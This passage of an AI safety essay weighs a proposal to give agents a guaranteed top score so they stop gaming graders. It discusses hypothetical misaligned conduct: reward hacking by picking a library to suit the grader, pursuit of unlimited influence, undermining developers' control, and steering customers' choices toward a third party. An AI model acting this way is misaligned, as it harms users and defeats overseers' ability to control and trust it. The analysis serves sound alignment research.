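For the long jobs, another option is to satisfy the model's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, as some AI safety researchers propose. If an agent wants a high score, developers could give it the top score after every job unless they catch it undermining their control, without using that score to change the deployed model. An agent sure of its score would have no reason to choose a library to suit the grader, and any wish to help the user would have more influence on its choice. Hunger is a rough parallel, since it isn't a moral motive but seldom leads people to steal where food is easy to get.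 However, the agent may not believe the developers' promise, or it may stop trying after a few failed attempts if the score was what kept it going.

The main objection is that a model may have other preferences too. *Can the AI be satisfied* argues that if any one of a model's preferences can't be satisfied, the whole set can't be either. Suppose a model's utility is s + t, where s is its score, which can't exceed 1, and t is its influence, which has no limit. Once developers have given it s = 1, only more influence can make it better off. Supporters of the proposal accept that this could make things worse, because pursuing score would no longer compete with pursuing influence, although the model would still risk losing its score if caught.

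The proposal therefore makes sense only when developers have good evidence that the model has no objective more ambitious than getting a high score. This is harder to establish than the fact that it seeks a high score. The proposal would also do little about an objective of helping V, because satisfying that objective would mean letting the agent make customers' choices for V's benefit.
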